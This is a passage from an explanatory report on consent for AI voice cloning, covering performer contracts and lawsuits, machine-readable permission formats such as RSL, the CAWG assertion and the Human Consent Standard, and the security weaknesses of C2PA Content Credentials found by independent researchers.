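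The ruling settled only whether the claims could proceed. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the copyright claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The court later gave both sides until 5 May 2026 to finish gathering facts. On 27 May, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) invoked the section of the bankruptcy code that halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt business. There had been no trial, so no jury had decided whether Lovo broke its promises. If the actors eventually win, they will have to compete with Lovo's other creditors for whatever money remains.

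### Old contracts and new buyouts

Other performers signed contracts broad enough to permit cloning before anyone had cloning in mind. The British voice actor Greg Marston recorded speech for IBM under a 2005 contract that gave the company perpetual rights and let it sell his voice to others. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that he had come across an AI version of his voice on another company's website. Unlike Lehrman, who could point to a restriction that Lovo had accepted, Marston had signed away control of his voice.

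Some new contracts are just as broad but mention AI openly. In October 2026 the British performers' union Equity warned its members about the terms of a video game casting (*Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting*, 2026). The performer would assign all rights to the publisher for a single fee, and the publisher could train AI models on the voice and use the work anywhere, forever. Equity points out that the publisher could then use the AI voice in a sequel without paying the performer again. It could also make the voice express opinions the performer would have refused to record.

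This offer meets one test of good consent, since it tells the performer what will happen to the voice. But it sets almost no limits, because it permits every use for all time. Encoding it in a machine-readable format would not help the performer, because every check would return "allowed".

### Can someone who needs the work refuse?

In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published an open letter against AI clauses in the contracts of child voice actors. More than 900 people signed it, according to *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026). In the letter, the association accuses a major studio, which it does not name, of refusing to remove such a clause from contracts for a long-running animated series. The agents argue that a child's voice should not become a "permanent commercial asset" before the child is old enough to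 decide.

A parent can sign for the child, but the studio has tied the acting job to the clone, so a family that wants only the job could lose it by refusing the clone. Adults face the same problem at the game casting, where Equity found no room to negotiate. A separate signature for the AI clause, like the one in SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, makes the clause harder to miss, but it gives performers a real choice only if the producer will still hire those who don't sign it.

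Marketplaces pressure performers less directly. No employer had to make a clone a condition of hiring Carroll. She told Royle that she had long feared training her own replacement, but that AI voices were already spreading with or without her. Her reasoning makes sense for one person, but if every voice actor follows it, the catalogue grows and each has less bargaining power.

ElevenLabs answers that its marketplace improves on the usual deal, in which a performer is paid once for a recording session. Voice owners earn each time a paying customer uses their voice, and they can leave. Bogart likes having no agents or gatekeepers between her and the customers. ElevenLabs's defence is fair when compared with the buyout Equity describes, since nobody in the Voice Library has to give up their voice forever. It is weaker on pay, because ElevenLabs sets the rate and can stop an owner's rewards at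 its discretion.

Equity urges performers to act together. It does not ask members to refuse all AI work, but it warns that accepting non-negotiable terms weakens the whole industry's resistance. Accarrino, a media executive, doubts that consent can solve the economic problem. A company that needs Ferrer's consent to use her voice can still use someone else's. In July 2025, Saga Communications replaced the voice-over talent at all 113 of its US radio stations with AI voices, and an actor who had refused to license her voice would have lost that work anyway.

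### Who can consent for the dead?

Many of the voices on ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace are those of dead people, including Judy Garland, Maya Angelou, Richard Feynman and Thomas Edison. Their estates or other rights holders decide on each request, and ElevenLabs works with CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the estates of dead celebrities. Requests to use Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head, which belong to the toy company Hasbro, go through the same process. Legally this makes sense, because in each case an owner is licensing a property. But unlike a fictional character, Angelou had wishes of her own, so her heirs have to judge what she would have accepted, and they may earn money by saying yes.

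Proving identity is also harder, because a dead person can't read a prompt aloud and the estate's paperwork and old recordings have to be enough. According to PYMNTS, ElevenLabs rebuilt the voices of Edison and Mark Twain from archival recordings. However, no recording of Twain is known to survive, so although an estate may be entitled to license his name, nobody alive can confirm that a voice is his. By November 2026 he no longer appeared in the catalogue.

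Letting estates decide still has advantages over letting nobody decide. Heirs can turn down a degrading project, and they often knew the person. Estates can also pursue unauthorised copies, which would probably appear with or without an official version. But Shi and DiFranzo's doubt that consent can cover whatever later happens to a model is most serious when the performer has died. A living performer who dislikes a new version of her clone can complain or withdraw, but after her death that depends on heirs who may not be listening to new versions or may have sold the rights.

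A performer's own instructions are better evidence of her wishes than an heir's guess. Under the 2023 film and television contract, a performer's consent continued after her death unless she had limited it. If she had died without consenting, the producer had to ask her legal representative, or the union if no representative could be found. Voice owners need similar rules, because a clone can outlast its owner. Carroll thinks of hers as retirement income and as a way to preserve her voice as it sounds at 35. The Voice Library Addendum has no clause on an owner's death, so anyone who shares a voice there should leave instructions about whether the clone may still be used after they die.

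## Writing permissions that software can read

Ferrer's contract binds her publisher, but outside software will never read it. A crawler that gathers training data, or a cloning service that receives one of her audiobooks from a stranger, can follow her wishes only if it can find them in a format it can read. Several groups have designed such formats, but they disagree about where the permission should be stored.

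### The address, the file and the person

A website owner can publish terms for everything at a web address. A crawler finds them easily because it already has the address. But the terms cover only the copies at that address, and only the site's owner can write them. Ferrer can set terms for the demo recordings on her own website, but not for recordings of her voice in the publisher's shop, on a podcast that interviewed her or on a pirate site with all her audiobooks.

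Terms can also be embedded in a media file, so they stay with it after someone downloads it. This stops helping if a program removes the terms, and it does nothing for a recording that never had them, such as one of a phone call.

The remaining option is to attach the terms to Ferrer herself. An entry in a consent registry could apply to every recording of her, wherever it appears, and to requests that involve no recording, such as a prompt for a narrator who sounds like Lucía Ferrer. But software must first work out whose voice is involved, and namesakes and sound-alikes make that hard.

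### Terms for a web address: Really Simple Licensing

Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The RSL Collective, which promotes a newer format, argues in its *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament that robots.txt gives publishers only a crude choice between letting crawlers in and shutting them out. A site that shuts them out to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results.

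The newer format is Really Simple Licensing, or RSL. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) appeared on 10 December 2025, with editors from Condé Nast, Yahoo, Automattic and Fastly among others. A crawler that follows it works like this:

1. It finds a link to the site's licence file, for instance in a "License" line in robots.txt or in the header that the server sends with a page.
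2. It downloads the licence and picks out the terms for the part of the site it wants.
3. It combines those terms. A rule for one folder overrides a rule for the whole site, and where the same use is both permitted and prohibited, the prohibition wins.
4. If the licence names a licence server, the crawler gets a licence there before it fetches anything, even when the licence is free.
5. It checks again later for changes, after 30 days unless the site sets another interval.

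The list of uses is short. `ai-train` means training or fine-tuning a model. `ai-input` means feeding the content to a finished model, and `ai-index` means adding it to an AI system's internal index. `ai-all` covers these three and any other AI use, while `search` covers ordinary search results with links and short excerpts. For the folder of demos on her site, Ferrer could write:

```xml
<content url="/demos/">
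  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    <prohibits type="usage">ai-all</prohibits>
  </license>
</content>
```

These terms suit a page of demos. Casting directors can still find her through a search engine, and the terms forbid both kinds of cloning, since the quick kind feeds a recording to an already trained model.

RSL fits her licence to the publisher much less well. It can limit a permission to broad classes of user, such as commercial, educational or governmental, but this doesn't separate the publisher from a car manufacturer, since both are commercial. It can also limit a permission by country, but people narrate in Spanish all over the world. The file can send a client to a page where the owner sells custom licences, but a person or a separate system has to handle the licensing from there.

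The core of RSL only states terms and helps crawlers find them. The committee also defined protocols for authorising crawlers and encrypting files. These could keep out a crawler that ignores the terms, but both are optional for sites and crawlers that adopt RSL.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, has an AI Preferences group that is drafting standard terms for how AI systems may use content. RSL allows for these terms, so publishers could use them in RSL files if the IETF agrees on them. The draft covers content rather than people, so it would help Ferrer state her preferences for her demos but not for her voice in general.

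### Terms inside the file: the CAWG assertion

Some media files carry Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. Each record is called a manifest, and each statement inside it is called an assertion. An industry coalition called C2PA maintains the technical standard. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), defines the assertion for AI permissions.

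The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft of version 1.1, has four standard entries:

| Entry | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| `cawg.data_mining` | May software extract text or data from the file to find patterns and trends? |
| `cawg.ai_inference` | May someone feed the file to a finished model to get a result? |
| `cawg.ai_training` | May someone use the file to train a model that does not generate media, such as a classifier? |
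| `cawg.ai_generative_training` | May someone use the file to train a model that can generate media? |

Each entry is set to `allowed`, `notAllowed` or `constrained`. `constrained` means that permission depends on conditions, which the rights holder can describe in a text field.

Suppose Ferrer attaches this assertion to the studio recordings from which the publisher will make a quick clone:

```json
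{
  "label": "cawg.training-mining",
  "data": {
    "entries": {
      "cawg.ai_training": { "use": "notAllowed" },
      "cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" },
      "cawg.ai_inference": {
        "use": "constrained",
        "constraint_info": "Cloning for Spanish audiobooks by my publisher only, 1 Jan to 31 Dec 2027. No advertising. Fee per finished hour."
      }
    }
  }
}
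```

The entries express the ban on training exactly, but everything else is in one line of prose. If the publisher wanted the slower kind of clone, Ferrer would have to change the generative training entry to `constrained` too, and explain in words which single model she allows. She has left out data mining because her contract doesn't mention it and every entry in the format is optional.

The finished chapters need their own assertion, but its inference entry is awkward to set. Setting it to `notAllowed` would forbid strangers from cloning her voice from the audiobook. Read literally, it would also forbid a deaf listener's phone from producing captions, because speech recognition also runs the file through a trained model.

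More fundamentally, these entries govern what goes into a model, while most of Ferrer's licence concerns what comes out. The four questions do not distinguish a novel from a car commercial, because the same recording and model can produce either.

A current language model could read Ferrer's sentence and would probably interpret it correctly. RSL Media's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* responds to a similar point about contracts by saying that a model's reading of a contract is interpretation, not enforcement. That is a fair reply. Two systems could reach different conclusions about whether "no advertising" covers the thirty-second extract in an online bookshop, whereas they would interpret `notAllowed` the same way. But the contract itself contains the same ambiguity, so a fixed code would only hide it.

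The working group's example of a condition is that a file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". This is a joke, since every English day name ends in "y", but it shows that the field accepts any condition and that simple software can't evaluate them. The draft therefore requires software to treat `constrained` as `notAllowed` unless it has further information.

Because of that default, a small inconsistency in the draft matters. The text field is `constraints_info` in the explanation but `constraint_info` in the formal definition and example. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers who add Content Credentials to files, also uses both spellings. Software that looks for the wrong one would find no conditions and treat Ferrer's conditional yes as a refusal.

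The guide also advises developers to record information that a person typed in as a "gathered" assertion, which the signer includes without vouching for it. It describes this as common for the training assertion. So a valid signature on the file doesn't necessarily mean that anyone checked whether Ferrer chose these terms.

### Why C2PA disowned the assertion

Official documents often give this assertion the wrong name. An EU consultation, for example, referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM is text and data mining). In January 2026, after the consultation, C2PA (2026) announced that its specification contains no standard assertion for text and data mining or for digital rights management. It considers both outside its scope, although others may build them on top of Content Credentials.

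The confusion goes back to version 1.4 of C2PA's own specification, which defined a training and data mining assertion with labels that began `c2pa.`. On 1 March 2024 Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe told the editor of a rival format that the assertion had moved to a new group, CAWG, concerned with identity, authorship and ownership. Rosenthol (2024) said everything remained technically the same. The labels had to change, though, because CAWG is not part of C2PA and cannot use its prefix. Files from before the move carry the old labels, and a program that searches only for `cawg.training-mining` will miss them.

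If Ferrer asks her publisher to "support C2PA", the publisher can do so fully and still publish her chapters with no statement about AI training.

### A proposal for broader consent assertions

Some CAWG members want machine-readable permissions to cover much more than training and mining. They propose adding consent assertions that specify what others may do with a file, who may do it, on what conditions, and what the creator rules out. The assertions are meant to serve performers, photographers, musicians, writers and companies. Each would hold only a flag or a fixed value, plus a link to a registry with the full terms.

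The existing assertion has three values, but the proposal reasonably describes it as a binary choice, because `constrained` without an explanation amounts to a refusal.

Under their design, Ferrer's file could include "advertising: no" in a form that any program could act on. Her dates and fee would be in the registry, where she could correct them without updating every copy of every chapter. But the file would then depend on a registry that someone has to run for as long as the recordings circulate, which may be decades for an audiobook.

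The current format already accepts custom entries, so a publisher could add one for advertising without waiting for the proposal. But only software programmed to recognize the publisher's private label could process the entry, and that would not include a stranger's cloning service.

DDT, which has a stake in the answer because it is developing its own consent record, told the group that software should check consent through a service separate from both the assertion that identifies the creator and the registry of trusted parties. It points out that in February 2026 the certificate company SSL.com began issuing production certificates for signing C2PA manifests, which can now cover scans of performers, and that this signing process has no field for consent. Separating consent from identity makes sense for Ferrer, because her permissions will change every time she signs or ends a contract,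 while her identity will stay the same.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions* page lists projects on identity, endorsements, metadata and training, but none yet on consent in general.

### Terms for a person: the Human Consent Standard

On 12 May 2026 the Human Consent Foundation, then called RSL Media, launched a standard centred on the person. Co-founder Eckart Walther also edited RSL 1.0, and the new standard's co-authors include a former head of engineering at Instagram and an entertainment lawyer. heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* reported that month that the specification was public but not final. The organisation later dropped "RSL" from its name, explaining that it does not license anything.

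Anyone who registers gives one of three answers, which work like a traffic light: allowed (green), allowed with terms (yellow) or prohibited (red). According to RSL Media (2026), the answers apply to four categories:

- **Work:** songs, films, books, screenplays, art and photography.
- **Identity:** name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes.
- **Characters:** protected fictional characters, including their names, looks and voices.
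- **Marks:** logos, trademarks, trade dress and fashion or jewellery design.

The registry opened on 23 June 2026 with only identity available. *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), the launch announcement carried by IT Business Net, said the others would follow soon. Registration was open to people in the United States and the European Union.

RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* explains that the standard is technically a module of RSL. Its terms, however, attach to a "Rights Subject", such as a person or a character, instead of to a file or page. An AI system is supposed to identify the subject, read the terms and, if they require it, request authorisation from a licence server.

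Walther told The Verge that AI systems can discover the standard through a website's robots.txt, according to *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026). That works for a crawler, but when a customer uploads an audio file to a cloning service, no website is involved, and the service has to decide on its own to query the registry.

The link to RSL creates another gap. Under RSL 1.0, software must ignore any extension it does not recognise, so a crawler could comply fully with RSL and never evaluate the terms attached to Ferrer's identity. This rule is normal in file formats, since without it every new module would break old software, but it means that software treats permissions in an unrecognised extension as if they were absent.

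Ferrer has to choose yellow, which means that conditions apply. Green would allow unrestricted use of her voice. She forbids almost everything, but if she chose red, a narration service that checked the registry before starting her publisher's next audiobook would see a refusal and might stop a job she wants.

Yellow does not specify the conditions. heise listed training, generation and imitation among the uses that the standard covers, but the sign-up form that Gizmodo described in June asked for a single level of consent for AI use, so a car manufacturer and a Spanish publisher would get the same answer. The manufacturer would have to ask before learning that it may not be welcome, and Ferrer would have to read the request and turn it down. This is fine for someone who gets two requests a month, and arguably better than any code, because she can judge each one.

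### What survives of Ferrer's licence

| Ferrer's term | RSL 1.0 | CAWG assertion | Human Consent Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of other models | Fixed value | Fixed value | Inside "allowed with terms" |
| Only her publisher | Classes of user, no names | Free text | Inside "allowed with terms" |
| Spanish audiobooks | No value for language or genre | Free text | Inside "allowed with terms" |
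| No advertising | No value | Free text | Inside "allowed with terms" |
| 2027 only | She must change the file on time | Free text | She must change her answer on time |
| Fee per finished hour | Link to a custom licence | Free text | Inside "allowed with terms" |

The two content-based formats each express only one of the six terms, AI training, as a value that simple software can act on. This is because the strongest push for machine-readable terms came from publishers worried about crawlers collecting their work for training. Performers' questions about genre, clients and dates came later, and the registry has so far dealt with them by giving people a place to receive permission requests.

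### Who uses these formats

Adoption is low where anyone has measured it. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports a scan of 502 publishers' websites by IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Only one site, IPTC's own, had images with the assertion, and it had four. The scan counted any of the assertion's three values, so even publishers willing to allow training had not used it to say so. The scan covered images, and audio publishers may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect them to be far ahead.

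RSL has more visible backing. By June 2026 its promoters claimed support from over 1,500 publishers, brands, technology companies and media organisations, according to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). Support from publishers shows that many site owners want to state terms, but it is little evidence of whether AI companies read them.

The foundation gives no number of sign-ups for the Human Consent Registry on its home page. It lists twelve supporters, including Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks, Creative Artists Agency and the Music Artists Coalition. None of the twelve develops AI models. Computer Weekly reported at the launch that AI systems "will be able to" check the registry. According to Venable, three questions will decide the standard's influence, and one is whether major developers will build such checks into their systems.

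Venable's lawyers expect the risk of bad publicity to help deter companies from ignoring Tom Hanks's stated wishes. That may protect Hanks, but ignoring Ferrer's wishes would not attract comparable publicity. The lawyers also see the registry as a useful written record of what a person wanted, even though the standard has no legal force of its own. An entry could therefore be worth making before any developer queries it.

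IPTC, which attended a London design workshop for the IETF's AI Preferences group, reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta also sent people. Attending did not commit the companies to using the group's vocabulary, but their crawlers are more likely to support one they helped to write than one from an outside group backed by film stars.

### Do crawlers obey?

All of these signals work only if the software that reads them complies. Robots.txt is the best precedent because it has been around the longest, and only some crawlers follow it. Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that crawlers follow strict instructions least often, and Ferrer's terms for her demos are about as strict as terms can be.

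Voluntary signals do have some effect. A crawler's owner loses little by slowing down or skipping one folder, but loses the data by obeying a ban on AI use, so the pattern is what one would expect from companies that weigh each request against what they would lose by complying. Signals are therefore most useful with companies that have some other reason to comply, such as a contract, a regulator or a reputation.

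A site can also block crawlers instead of trusting them to comply. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can do this at the network level, and RightsTech credits it with making robots.txt somewhat enforceable. A server can refuse to send Ferrer's demos to a crawler without a licence. This protects the files on her website, but it can't stop a cloning company from using a recording it already has.

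Permissions written for crawlers don't affect people who clone voices by hand. Someone who buys an audiobook and uploads a minute of it to a cloning site never encounters a robots.txt file, so only a check by the cloning company would help.

### One standard or several?

Venable's lawyers list fragmentation among the main risks, counting TDM AI, TDMRep, Spawning's ai.txt, the IETF draft and Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl alongside RSL and the Human Consent Standard. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024) lets website owners reserve their rights against text and data mining, in response to EU copyright law. RightsTech adds HAND ID, a registry of identifiers for real people and their digital likenesses that launched in 2024 and became an ISO standard in 2025. HAND mainly serves people who want to sell licences, such as athletes, while the Human Consent Standard was designed to stop unauthorised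 use.

Supporters of the newer formats answer that they do different jobs. According to the RSL Media FAQ, C2PA verifies authenticity, Spawning handles opt-outs from datasets, and Creative Commons offers licences. This argument has some merit, because a permission can be attached to a web address, a file or a person, and Ferrer would have a use for all three.

The argument does not justify using different vocabularies for the same refusal. In RSL, `ai-train` covers every kind of model, while CAWG separates models that generate media from models that do not. A photographer can use a CAWG assertion to let her pictures train a tumour detector but not an image generator. RSL's core list has no matching pair of terms, so a program that translated her assertion into RSL would have to forbid both uses or allow both. The Content Authenticity Initiative also tells developers not to use an older data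 mining property from IPTC's photo metadata for this purpose, so a photograph may carry a refusal in a field that new software skips.

Contradictions between permissions are worse than gaps in them. Suppose the publisher's website offers AI licences for everything in its shop, Ferrer's chapters carry `notAllowed` for generative training, and her registry entry is marked yellow. When RSL terms conflict, the prohibition applies, but this rule doesn't cover terms from other systems. The three systems share no rule for which one a developer should follow, so a developer who wants the data can honestly point to the website's offer.

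The same problem can arise when an actor prohibits any use of her face but the studio that owns her character allows it. Venable notes that the registry has no stated rule for studio-owned characters, jointly owned works or works made for hire.

Much of this trouble would go away if developers who found a refusal in any format treated the use as refused until someone with authority said otherwise. This would require no new standard, though developers would lose some data. Mistaken refusals would also do more damage, because a publisher who carelessly left the wrong value in a template could shut Ferrer out of work everywhere at once.

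## Content Credentials: what they prove and how they fail

Ferrer's publisher can put AI permissions in an audio file's Content Credential. C2PA (2025) describes its standard as opt-in, so software adds Content Credentials only if its maker chooses to support them. Because a credential is digitally signed, people often take it as proof that a recording is genuine or that its use is legitimate. The signature proves much less than that, and attackers can sometimes defeat even this limited proof.

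### How software signs a chapter

Suppose the publisher uses Ferrer's clone to narrate chapter one, in a program that follows version 2.3 of C2PA's specification. When the publisher exports the chapter, the program does the following:

1. **It gathers assertions.** One lists the actions that produced the file, here the creation of speech by an AI model. Others may hold the title or Ferrer's ban on AI training.
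2. **It hashes the audio.** A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a different string. The calculation skips the space reserved for the record itself, and sometimes other parts of the file. The result becomes another assertion.
3. **It writes a claim**, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
4. **It signs the claim** with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
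5. **It includes a certificate**, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular signer.
6. **It requests a timestamp.** An outside time-stamping authority signs a hash of the signature together with the current time. A program that is offline can skip this step.

In short form, with a₁, a₂ and so on for the assertions:

```
h = hash(audio)
C = [hash(a₁), hash(a₂), ...]   (one of the assertions contains h)
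S = sign(signer's key, C)
T = sign(time authority's key, hash(S) + time)
```

If someone changes a word of the narration, the audio no longer matches h. If they then change h, the assertion containing it no longer matches its hash in C. If they change C as well, the signature S fails, and they can't make a new one without the private key. The timestamp T depends on S, but neither C nor S depends on T.

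### What a validator checks

A validator, the program that checks these records, reads the last manifest in the file and recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the audio. It then checks the signature and traces the certificate to an authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains a default list, and a validator may let its users add others. If it finds a trusted timestamp, the validator assesses the certificate as of that time, so a signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. It also looks for signs that the certificate has been revoked, or cancelled, for instance because somebody misused its key.

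C2PA grades the result:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record follows the rules of the format |
| Valid | The signature also matches, it dates from the certificate's lifetime, and the validator has found no revocation |
| Trusted | The certificate also leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list |

A separate test compares the audio with its hash. None of these grades shows whether the assertions are true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and under its trust model, the person examining the file decides what to believe based on who signed it.

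### Links to earlier files

C2PA calls the earlier files used to make a piece of media its ingredients, and its implementation guidance distinguishes three relationships. If the publisher trims a chapter, the untrimmed version is the parent of the new one. Theme music is a component. Ferrer's studio recording, which the cloning software used as its reference, is an input. When a program adds an ingredient that has its own manifest, it has to validate that manifest and store the result, so one file can contain a chain of records.

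C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) shows how an AI tool can record its prompts and reference files as inputs. If cloning companies did this, someone who found a clip of Ferrer's clone could follow the links back to her recording and read the terms attached to it.

The white paper offers this as guidance, though, and a cloning service can describe its output as newly created without listing the recording it copied. Later software may also redact assertions from an ingredient's record. It must declare each redaction, and a validator rejects any redaction of the list of actions or the file's hash, but no such rule protects AI permissions. If an editor removed Ferrer's training ban, the file would show that something was missing but still pass validation.

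### Whose name is on the record

The signer of a Content Credential is usually a product. In version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA designed its default trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software, and stopped identifying people in assertion metadata. A valid signature on Ferrer's chapter therefore attributes the record to the publisher's export program.

The *Identity Assertion* from the Creator Assertions Working Group, which also maintains the training and data mining assertion, lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and bind it to a file, and optionally to particular assertions inside the file. Ferrer could bind her identity to the training ban itself. This would fix a weakness of permissions typed in by a person, which the signing program may pass along without vouching for them.

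An identity assertion would not turn the record into a licence, because it is meant for whoever produced the file or had it produced. For an ordinary chapter that is the publisher, whose identity is no evidence that Ferrer agreed. If Ferrer signed a chapter narrated by her clone, that would be good evidence that she approved it. But she would have to sign each recording separately, which is manageable for an audiobook but not for a phone agent that speaks all day. Controlling a digital identity also does not prove a person's legal name, so namesakes remain a problem.

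### A valid record of an unauthorised clone

Suppose a stranger uploads a minute of Ferrer's audiobook to a careless cloning service and has the clone recommend a car. The service signs the result and records that its AI model made the speech that afternoon. The record is valid, trusted and accurate even though nobody asked Ferrer for permission, because none of the validator's checks involve the person whose voice was cloned.

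| | Ferrer agreed | Ferrer did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid record** | The publisher's chapter, as exported | The car advertisement, as the cloning service exported it |
| **No record** | The same chapter after an app has re-encoded it | The same advertisement after somebody has posted it on a site that strips records |

Software that treats a valid record as permission would accept the advertisement, and AI systems do sometimes make this mistake when they decide whether to generate a likeness. Software would also flag the licensed chapter if it treated a missing record as a warning.

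Even so, the record on the advertisement would help Ferrer identify which service to complain to. However, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, checking a signature can show that nobody has altered an assertion since signing, but it cannot reveal unrecorded events or show that a scene really happened.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

A camera can attach valid credentials to a fake photograph, as Nikon learned in 2025. That August it launched its Authenticity Service on the Z6III for news organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust. In early September Adam Horshack, a user of the DPReview photography forum, got around the authenticity check by misusing one of the camera's shooting modes, according to Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He later had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying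 a plane. The cryptography worked as designed, so the hash matched the picture and the certificate was genuine, even though the camera had never photographed the scene.

Nikon suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped more users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Even so, Heise's *Photo news* reported that some websites where people check pictures continued to accept the fakes.

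Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation of the camera's certificate to November 2025. Months later they checked one of Horshack's AI images with two validators that C2PA's own program had certified. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. If somebody misused the key that signs Ferrer's chapters, her publisher could revoke the certificate, but listeners' software might still trust the forgeries.

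### What the security analysis found

The Nikon image is one of four demonstrations in that study, which the researchers describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Another member, Neal Krawetz, had already published a critique of C2PA in 2024. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of the program through which C2PA certifies products. They also used formal methods, which search mathematically for ways a protocol can fail.

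C2PA's two security claims are that validators can detect tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file. The researchers argue that any such system needs three more properties: the signing program and the validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with one another, and a validator should detect any change to the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of these five properties.

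The researchers describe the underlying cryptography of hashes and signatures as battle tested. All five properties fail because a validator may accept a certificate even when an attacker is known to hold its key, and that attacker can sign anything. If nobody has misused the key, changing the protected audio still invalidates the signature.

**Replaceable timestamps.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. The researchers did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date without noting that it might not be the original. The date can decide a dispute over a licence that ends on a fixed day. Someone could make a chapter that the publisher narrated in December 2027 appear to date from 2028, after Ferrer's permission had ended. The researchers propose putting evidence of the time inside the signed assertions.

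Validators don't always check whether a signing certificate has been revoked. A validator first looks for a reply about the certificate's status that the signing program stored in the file. If there is none, the validator may ask the certificate authority online. A validator that skips this query issues an informational code and can still report the file as valid. C2PA made the query optional to protect privacy, since it can reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. C2PA also forbids the main alternative, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, because such lists can be large.

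Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the lists protect privacy much better than queries do. This seems right, because someone who downloads a whole list doesn't reveal which entry they care about. The lists might burden a phone, but that hardly justifies forbidding them on a news organisation's server.

A stricter check would still leave the problem of forgeries signed before the revocation. According to C2PA's security document, validators can keep validating a manifest indefinitely, even after its certificate has been revoked. This protects honest photographers, whose old pictures would otherwise become suspect because of someone else's later misuse, but it also protects fakes signed before anyone noticed the flaw. When a company learns that a product has been signing false records for weeks, it needs to be able to cancel everything from that period.

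**Validators that disagree.** The same file can pass in one tool and fail in another, and users can get conflicting answers about whether AI made it. The specification allows much of this disagreement. A validator has to support only one version of the specification, may ignore parts of a record it does not recognise, and may use additional trust lists. These freedoms make validators easier to build, but together they leave Ferrer unable to predict what a listener will see. The researchers also blame missing information, such as which version of the specification the signing program followed.

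**Unprotected parts of the file.** A signing program can leave parts of a file out of the hash, for example so that a photographer can delete a picture's location for privacy without invalidating the whole record. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes location data. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. Audio files often keep titles and credits in ordinary tags. If the publisher's program excluded those tags, somebody could replace Ferrer's name with another narrator's and the signature would still be valid. The researchers suggest protecting the whole file and handling later deletions with additional signatures.

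An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later in two checking tools, although the file had not changed. Researchers say that some media have become unverifiable within months, partly because certificates expired. A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this. Without one, the validator checks the certificate against the current date, so the record fails once the certificate has expired. The study compares this short lifespan with US rules that require officials to keep election records for 22 months. An audiobook can stay on sale for decades, so the publisher should insist on trusted timestamps and keep its own copies of the licence and the original files.

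C2PA certifies products mainly based on what their makers report. It does not examine source code or test how products work, and it sets no security requirements for validators. A certified validator may therefore violate the specification, and one that follows the specification has its flaws too. Golaszewski and colleagues call for independent security audits. Until C2PA requires them, a platform that relies on a certified validator should test it, including with a revoked certificate.

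### What versions 2.3 and 2.4 changed

C2PA dates version 2.3 to December 2025. In announcing it, C2PA (2026) emphasized support for live video, plain text documents and another audio format, and better detection of tampering. It reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. It also said that its certification program helps ensure that products displaying a Content Credentials badge handle the data accurately. That claim is hard to reconcile with how the program worked when the researchers studied it.

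Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. One change lets a signing program declare which version it followed, but the declaration is optional. Version 2.3 also keeps the ban on revocation lists, leaves the online revocation check optional, and allows excluded regions in another type of hash.

The researchers say version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. C2PA still used that version as the reference text for its white paper on AI content, published on 30 July. The white paper covers labelling, such as how to name the AI model that made a file or mark the part of a recording that AI changed, and does not address the security criticisms. C2PA's best defence is still the privacy argument in the specification, which answers the criticism that revocation checks are optional,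 but not the criticisms that timestamps can be replaced and certification is self-reported.

### What happens when somebody uploads the file

Most people who hear Ferrer's clone outside the publisher's shop will never receive a record to check. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance that platforms may routinely remove or corrupt metadata, and that this is common on social media. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip the credentials.

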